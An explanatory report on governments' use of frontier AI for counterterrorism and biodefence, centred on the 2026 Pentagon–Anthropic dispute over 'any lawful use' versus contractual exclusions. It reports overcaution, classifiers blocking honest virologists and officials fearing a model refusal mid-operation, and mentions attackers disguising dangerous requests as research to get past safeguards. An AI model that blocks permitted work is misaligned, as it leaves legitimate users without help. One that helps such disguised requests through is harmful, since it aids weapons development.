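# Government Use of Frontier AI for Counterterrorism and Biodefence, and the Question of Refusing Access

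## Background: the agencies, the threats and the kinds of access

Governments want to use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) against terrorism and biological attack. They hope the models will help them find plots, detect and treat outbreaks, and measure what an attacker could do with the same tools. The companies that build the models must decide what to supply, to which agencies and on what terms. Most disputes over those decisions are American or British and date from 2025 and 2026.

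Biodefence is work to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological agents, whether they come from an attack, an accident or nature. Suppose that virologists at a biodefence laboratory are working on a treatment and put their questions to Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic sells to the public. Fable 5 will pass many of these questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it does this with requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same answers could help someone make a weapon. So the laboratory asks Anthropic for a version of Fable 5 that will answer the questions itself.

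If the company agrees, the treatment may come sooner. But the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm, and each additional person with access to a less restricted model could misuse it or leak a password. The agency might also use the model for work the company never intended. If the company declines, the virologists continue with worse tools or go to a competitor. The harm from refusing therefore depends on replaceability, the degree to which another supplier would provide the same benefit.

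### Who asks, and for what

Intelligence services want AI to help them read the material they collect. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, lists foreign intelligence analysis of human trafficking, covert influence and sabotage campaigns, and signs of coming military activity. Police and domestic security services need similar help with tips, messages and travel records, and they are looking for very few people. The base rate of terrorist plotters, meaning their share of the population searched, is so low that most of the people flagged by even an accurate system will be innocent.

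Defence departments want to use frontier AI for a wide range of work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) referred in an announcement to "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps on its own, for combat, intelligence and office administration. The Maven Smart System, which is already in service, merges intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops. Claude is deeply integrated into it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (February 2026).

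National laboratories and public-health bodies mostly want help with science. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is pairing an OpenAI model with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological or chemical threats). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen mutant enzymes. For public-health agencies, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* mentions early warning, diagnostics and outbreak planning. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money for much the same purposes, according to a government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. So far, nearly all of this is stated intent, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the models. Livermore's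 programme director says only that his team is "examining how" such tools can help.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are testing institutes. They want access to models to find out how dangerous the models are, rather than to contain outbreaks or find suspects.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people, using explosives, chemicals, pathogens or other means. Specialists on biological risk still cite the attack of 20 March 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

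Few terrorist groups have had Aum Shinrikyo's means. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology. Bleek's account relies largely on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) used in *Aum Shinrikyo*.

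The sect tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it brewed perhaps 450 metric tons of liquid that it believed to be botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Apparently nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member reportedly slipped into a fermenting tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1992 the sect turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it began mass production and spread 10 to 20 tons of slurry, at first from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The bacteria came from a vaccine strain, and the sect most likely never had a virulent one.

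Sarin was the sect's substitute for biological weapons. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) reports that Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said at the launch of his study that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect's virologist had never acquired that feel for bacteria. Production was as much of an obstacle as skill, since the home-made equipment produced large volumes of liquid, none of which worked.

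Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the sect's failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people commonly claim. Bleek is more cautious. He agrees that the sect would have faced further obstacles had it overcome those that stopped it, but he attributes its failure as much to incompetence as to the difficulty of the task. A later group might make fewer mistakes, and Aum is a single, very unusual case.

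Several specialists told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that they fear AI will lower the barriers for the next such group. Aum's history only partly supports that fear, because the sect did not fail for lack of written information. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other sources, such as the internet. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the Financial Times that scientists do not yet agree on how large the risk is.

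### Why a safeguard also stops defenders

A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may not do with its models. The large developers all forbid terrorism. A written rule does little to stop someone willing to lie, so developers also add technical barriers. Anthropic's are typical. It uses small automated systems called classifiers to check what users ask and what the model produces. When a classifier flags a biology question, the weaker Opus 5 answers instead of Fable 5.

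A classifier works on text, which seldom establishes who is asking or why. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know that legitimate and dangerous research overlap, and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Any rule strict enough to block most of these attackers will also block some honest virologists.

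Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It accepted many false alarms because it reasoned that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and by its own measurements the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Professional research in virology and drug design remained blocked, so the laboratory in the opening example gained almost nothing.

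### Four kinds of access

An agency can buy ordinary commercial access, which gives it the same model, usage policy and classifiers as any other customer. This is enough for drafting, translation and much software work. The Pentagon gives many of its staff general-purpose models through an Army platform.

Classified networks are government systems cut off from the public internet so that they can handle secrets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy a model on them, through its investor Amazon. Secrecy makes it hard for a developer to monitor for misuse as it does with ordinary customers, so it has to rely more on the wording of the contract.

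Trusted access gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, shifting the check from the question to the person asking it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model sold in two forms: Fable 5.1 for everybody, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for approved security teams and life scientists. Mythos 5.1's successor, Mythos 5.2, is also open only to vetted organizations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a "less restricted version" of OpenAI's services for chosen institutions. This version gives fuller answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything to do with weaponization.

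OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets fairly demanding conditions. A customer may use the programme only for the work in its approved application. It must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee access, and report any suspected breach within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion, which matters more to an agency in the middle of an outbreak than to a university department.

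Testing access lets a government institute measure a model's dangers but not use the model in operations. The public version is poorly suited to these tests because its safeguards affect the results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from June 2026, describes how several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model. To find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, testers need a copy without them, and that copy would also do the most harm if it leaked.

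### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

Developers' policies on national-security work have loosened over time. In 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It said it would still work with military customers in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

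The general-purpose chatbots that followed also came with restrictive policies. OpenAI's banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic wrote its first contractual exceptions for intelligence analysis but kept its limits on weapons. Its *Usage Policy* now allows exceptions more generally, with terms tailored to a government customer's mission and legal authority, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and Google withdrew its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

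On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending could be far lower. Google, which had withdrawn from the Defense Department's Project Maven, was now supplying the department again. The announcement covered the speed of adoption and the range of missions, but did not mention any uses that the suppliers might rule out.

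### Four things called refusal

News reports use "refusal" for several different acts, and an argument about one often doesn't hold for the others. A developer may decline a contract, as Google did when it chose not to renew its Project Maven contract. The agency then loses that company's help with that work but can look for another supplier.

A developer may also sell the model with exclusions, which are uses that the contract bars even where the law would allow them. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use", with no further limits set by the supplier. An agency that accepts exclusions can still use the model for everything else, including most of what a counterterrorism analyst or a vaccine designer would do with it.

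Sometimes the model itself declines a request, or a classifier diverts it, without any executive having considered the case. The rule that affected the virologist at the start of this section was written for millions of unknown users, and the remedy may be better software or a place in a trusted-access programme.

Lastly, a government may cut off a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal US finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. At least five agencies were then using or testing Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Energy, which had no part in the dispute over weapons. The government can also restrict a developer's ability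 to serve its other customers. In June 2026 it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company had to withdraw Mythos 5 until officials approved its return to a set of American organizations.

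## The case for supplying every lawful use

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" goes back to a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department. In it, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the term into every contract for AI services and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A speaker on a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recalls that the department had until then accepted Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous operations.

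### What the Pentagon asked for in February 2026

By mid-February the department was pressing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to accept use for "all lawful purposes" on both classified and unclassified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, calling the request simple and common-sense and saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

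Parnell also said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The two sides disagreed about more than this suggests, because Anthropic's exclusions affected work that the department wanted to do. About a week later, Emil Michael, the undersecretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he wanted AI-directed lasers to shoot down drone swarms too large for any human to stop. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he also complained that Anthropic would not let the department use its model to collect public information on people in bulk.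 Michael would presumably say that the lasers are purely defensive and the data collection is lawful.

### Who signed, and on what terms

OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Department of War by 28 February. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols, according to the clause printed in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI says it also kept some limits of its own. Google followed in late April. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, 9to5Google reports.

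On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some accounts count eight (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, for information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7 networks, for highly restricted data. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the published term as "lawful operational use" and describes a broad range of work, including combining data, helping troops understand a situation and supporting their decisions, across combat, intelligence and administration. The announcement mentions neither terrorism nor disease, though intelligence work would presumably include the search for terrorists. Google's own list of the work it supports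 is less contentious and includes logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure.

Little else about the terms is public. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She requested the full texts and asked whether all eight were the same and why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. The eight companies include cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, so not all of them offer a substitute for Claude.

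The companies that signed gave brief reasons. OpenAI wrote that it believes in democracy, that powerful AI requires close work with the democratic process, and that the people defending the country should have the best tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "everyone should be willing to accept" the terms, according to The Mary Sue. These companies were also gaining a customer that a competitor had just lost. Officials, who also have a stake, argue the case more fully, and outside writers support parts of it.

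### Elected governments answer for security

In a democracy, someone the public can remove should decide whether an agency may run a model over a million travel records to find one bomber. A wrong decision could lead to deaths or violate the privacy of innocent people. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and investors. The company should therefore supply the model for any lawful use the government chooses.

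The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives the official version of this case, which rests on a chain of command that runs from the people through the elected president to the soldier. Emil Michael was more combative, writing that the Pentagon will always follow the law but "will not yield to the desires of any profit ..." (quoted in Lazarus, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes much of this. According to Free Malaysia Today, he accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

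Warren's letter points to the argument's weak premise. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and Congress can't question an official about a contract it has not read. In reply, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level of command. But those officials answer to the president. For the argument to work in secret programmes, somebody outside the executive also has to see the terms and the uses. A congressional committee with the right clearances could do this.

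### Law and internal rules already limit use

Officials say the department already has many rules. Michael mentions restrictions, policies and safety tests from his own bureaucracy, the Federal Aviation Administration and other regulators. A standing directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The argument is that a contract is better without a supplier's own exclusions, because an exclusion either repeats the law and adds nothing, or forbids something lawful and so lets a private company make a rule that the legislature did not make.

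But something may be legal only because the legislature has not yet addressed it. Warren notes that the department regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who says current law does not restrict the conclusions AI can draw by combining such data. Internal rules are even weaker because the executive can rewrite them. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

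On data, Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so it is odd for them to forbid the government to do it. He adds that domestic surveillance is not the Pentagon's business, saying "we're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security". This may reassure people about the Pentagon, but it does little to reassure them about counterterrorism inside the United States, which is largely the work of the FBI and Homeland Security. Trump addressed the June memorandum to the heads of both.

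### A supplier's veto could fail an agency in mid-operation

Michael says he became alarmed after the raid of early January 2026 in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. He says an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role in the raid. Until recently, Claude had been the only model cleared for classified settings. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he asked himself what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" during the next such operation. Anthropic denies that it raised concerns about the raid and says it has never tried to limit the use of its technology in an ad hoc way.

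The argument is the same whichever account is right. An agency that builds its work around a model needs it most when there is no time to find another. A supplier that can switch the model off, or whose safeguards can block a request halfway through a task, puts lives at risk whatever its intentions, so no supplier should have that power. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, finds the grievance understandable. He writes that when Google left Project Maven, analysts lost the tools they had been promised for handling an overwhelming volume of drone footage, and some programmes had to start again. But Google left by letting its contract lapse, which any supplier can do whatever the contract's terms.

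The main difficulty with this argument is that a contract can rule out certain uses of a model and still forbid the supplier to disable it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* separates who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. The White House has dealt with control directly by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

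Officials can reply that software often enforces exclusions, and software makes mistakes. A senior official complained to Axios that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications. Such errors do happen to people with good reasons for asking, as when classifiers send virologists to a weaker model. That is a good argument for letting an agency adjust the filters, as Google agreed to do, but a much weaker one against an exclusion that exists only in a contract.

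### Agencies cannot list every use in advance

Michael says that when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes. He spent three months describing scenarios, such as an incoming missile, and says the company granted exceptions one at a time. He objected that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people, or predict its needs for the next 20 years. Michael also says Anthropic suggested that he call whenever he needed another exception, a claim Anthropic has called "patently false".

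The argument applies to biodefence at least as strongly as to missiles. Suppose an unknown pathogen appears in three cities. Within days an agency might want a model to predict mutations, reconstruct how somebody could have made the organism, and search travel records for whoever released it. Nobody would have listed those tasks in a contract two years earlier. If permission takes a week to negotiate, it may come too late, so the agency needs general permission from the start.

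A short list of prohibitions avoids most of this problem because it allows everything not on the list. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* distinguishes contracts that list what a customer may do from those that list what it may not. Lawyers already use terms such as "as appropriate" for cases they cannot foresee. Anthropic says it asked for only two exclusions, and neither would stop an agency from studying a pathogen.

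The senior official told Axios that both categories have wide grey areas, and that the Pentagon can't negotiate individual cases with a supplier. He has a point, especially in counterterrorism. If an agency screens every airline passenger to find one terrorist cell, two competent lawyers could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance. This is a decisive argument against 25 pages of restrictions. When there are only two exclusions, it justifies careful definitions and a quick way to settle doubtful cases, but not a right to every lawful use.

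### Rivals and terrorists observe no such limits

Hegseth's January memo treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In June the White House added that America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and Michael points to China's ability to give drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. Terrorists are even less constrained, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo would ignore usage policies and look for models without safeguards. If adversaries use AI for anything that helps them, a government puts its own public at a disadvantage by giving up lawful uses, and it should not do so because a supplier asks.

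However, an adversary's freedom to use AI in a particular way does not show that the use works. Amodei argues that current systems are too unreliable to select targets without a human in control, and a weapon that hits the wrong people is no advantage in a race. Hegseth's answer to this kind of doubt, in his memo, is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as its users intend. He did not estimate either risk. His judgement may be right for translation or logistics, where mistakes do little harm, and wrong for choosing targets.

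The comparison with rivals also cannot justify everything that rivals do, since the White House itself faults them for disregarding civil liberties. Those who defend the comparison have to argue that American law sets the right limits, so they still have to address the gaps Warren describes.

### What the position has to show

A government may refuse to buy AI on any terms other than "any lawful use". Amodei himself called it the department's prerogative to choose contractors that share its vision. It is harder to show that a company should supply every lawful use. A commentator for Lawfare considers this a simple case, since a company may decide which uses it sells and a government that dislikes the limits can buy another product. To answer him, defenders of "any lawful use" need examples of lawful uses that a narrow exclusion would block and whose loss would leave people less safe. Michael's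 examples concern missiles and drones. For counterterrorism, the most likely candidate is bulk analysis of purchased data, so they would have to show that such analysis finds plotters. It is hard to think of an example for biodefence.

Supporters of supplying every lawful use also have to show that someone can enforce the legal limit. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that legality is the department's responsibility "as the end user". That is reassuring only if the department's lawyers are free to say no, and in February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, the Associated Press reports. If the department alone decides what the law allows, and does so in secret, a contract for every lawful use lets it use the AI for nearly anything it wants.

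## The case for supplying with fixed exclusions

A developer that doubts whether the law alone will restrain a security agency can still sell to the agency and write a few exclusions into the contract. Anthropic is the main proponent of this position and kept to it in February 2026 under threat of losing all its government business.

### From the Maduro raid to the designation

Anthropic's two exclusions predate the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department's terms for using Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret clearance. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides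 discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

The talks soon ran into difficulty. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Amodei outraged Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, with his answer to a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States.

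On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), but two sources told Axios the same (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid*). A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic's question about the raid suggested the company "might not approve". Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, Reuters reported. Both statements may be true, because an Anthropic employee allegedly put the question to Palantir (Daily Sabah, *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, 2026). The court's order appears to cover the same episode, though it doesn't name the operation. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop Claude's use, and nobody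 disputes that Amodei told the department the company had no objection to it.

Meanwhile, Amodei and Michael were arguing by email. In mid-January, Amodei explained his proposed limits and wrote that he based them on how the models behave and fail, not on "second-guessing" the department's expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

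Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Alternatively, it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

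Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the other implied that his company was a danger to it. The designation would have cut off the same product that the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to provide. That conflict remains even if, as an official could reply, a department may well depend on a supplier it distrusts.

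At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". In August the court ruled the designation unlawful. Anthropic has challenged a second designation, made under a different statute, in a separate case.

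### Amodei's two exclusions

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) begins with the uses he is glad to supply Claude for, noting that it already helped with intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" and calls partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Most of a counterterrorism agency's work falls well within these limits.

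He first excludes mass domestic surveillance, mainly because the law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, and until recently agencies had only enough analysts to combine records for a small number of people. A capable model can combine them automatically for everyone. So under the same law, a practice that legislators tolerated when nobody could read most of the data could now give the government a detailed picture of any resident's life.

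The first part of this argument is well supported. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that commercial data brokers sell location histories, purchase histories and demographic details in bulk. An interviewee in the article says that analysing data, rather than collecting it, is now the limit on surveillance. The Spokesman-Review describes a 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which found that agencies treat bought data as publicly available and so see no need for a warrant. The office also warned that such data can reveal intimate facts and be misused to pry. Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* compares Amodei's description with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Court wrote that the location records held by phone companies reveal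 a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations".

Civil-liberties groups say the purchases violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The government has argued that they are legal. If the groups are right, Amodei's exclusion forbids only what the Constitution already forbids, and the Pentagon could have accepted it without giving anything up. If the government is right, the exclusion forbids something agencies can now legally do. Amodei takes this second view, and told Michael in an email that US law does permit domestic surveillance.

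According to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Anthropic also wanted this exclusion because it feared that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, might retrieve far more than its users intended and so break privacy laws by accident. That concern is about how well the model works, and testing could settle it.

The second exclusion is fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that select and attack targets with no human involved. He says they may prove critical to national defence, and objects only because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" and using them this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. He says he offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that it did not accept. His statement contains no error rates or test results, so readers have to take the judgement largely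 on trust. But Anthropic knows its own model's failures better than most, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate them.

Improved models and proper oversight would presumably end the second exclusion. What would end the first is less clear. If Amodei's objection is that Congress has not yet addressed the question, he should give way once it passes a law, even a permissive one. But he also calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls it a violation of fundamental rights. On that view, the company should refuse even if Congress approved.

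### A suspect's files and a city's phones

Suppose an allied service seizes the laptop of a named man abroad whom it suspects of planning a bombing. The laptop holds 40,000 messages in three languages. An American analyst asks Claude to translate them, list the people the man writes to and flag any mention of dates, places or chemicals. This is the kind of foreign intelligence work Amodei supports. The agency already had a reason to suspect him, and the model saves it weeks of reading.

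Now suppose the agency has no suspect. It buys a year of phone-location records for everyone in an American city. It has Claude work out where each person sleeps, works and worships and whom they meet, then rank everyone by resemblance to past plotters. The purchase may be legal. Amodei's exclusion bars the search because the agency would be compiling a file on every resident before it had grounds to suspect any of them. Without this search, the agency could miss a plotter who has no foreign contacts and so would not turn up in the first one.

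Most real cases would fall between these two. Suppose the laptop shows that the man wrote to 12 Americans. Checking purchased location records for those 12 looks like ordinary detective work. But if each person met 100 others in the past year, checking the 12 Americans' contacts covers up to 1,200 people, and checking those people's contacts covers up to 120,000. At some point this becomes mass surveillance, but Amodei's statement includes no numerical threshold. It is also unclear whom the exclusion protects. Anthropic sometimes refers to "domestic" surveillance and sometimes to surveillance of "Americans", and only the first term covers a foreign student living in Ohio.

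The negotiators seem to have tried a different kind of exclusion at the end of the talks, based on the type of data. People briefed on them said that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs electronic spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. Michael wanted to analyse that kind of data, including locations and web browsing.

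An analyst can apply a rule about the source of the data without counting how many people a search covers. But the rule would stop the agency from checking purchased records on a single suspect. Read literally, it might also stop a military epidemiologist from using phone-movement data to forecast the spread of an outbreak, which is about as close as either exclusion comes to affecting biodefence. And it would still let the agency run very large searches through intercepted messages, including some written by Americans.

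The exclusion on weapons has similar problems. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, supports it, but his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) describes it as covering operations "without a human-enabled off switch". A gun that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the exclusion as Coons describes it, yet still break Amodei's rule. The lasers that Michael wants for shooting down drone swarms are also hard to classify. They would be fully autonomous weapons, but it is doubtful whether a laser that only destroys drones counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", the phrase in the court's account of the terms. Michael rejected that kind of distinction, telling Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive".

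The critics are right that the terms are vague. Anthropic's defenders can reply that "unreasonable" in the Fourth Amendment is vaguer still, although courts have had more than two centuries to interpret it. They can also argue that a disputed case would cause little delay, because the exclusions are purely contractual and Anthropic can neither see how the department uses the model nor block a use. In an emergency, the department would follow its own reading of the contract and argue with Anthropic afterwards.

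That reply suggests that the exclusions place little burden on the government, but also that they do little to protect the public. It somewhat weakens another of Anthropic's claims, that to the best of its knowledge the exclusions have not affected a single government mission, because a company that can't see how its customer uses the model would not necessarily know.

### Support from outside Anthropic

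Coons calls the two limits "commonsense policies" that vast majorities of Americans support. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic. It also quotes the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig praising Amodei's statement as an act of "integrity and principle". The Lawfare commentator who thought a company was entitled to choose what it sells also likes Anthropic's attempt to draw lines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agrees with Amodei that current law is poorly equipped for AI surveillance.

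On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI and most of the field share Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the limits OpenAI kept reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI also reportedly kept the model in the cloud and placed its own security-cleared engineers in the Pentagon. OpenAI therefore nominally holds a version of Anthropic's position. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers doubted OpenAI's safeguards could be as strong, since Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because the full contract is not public.

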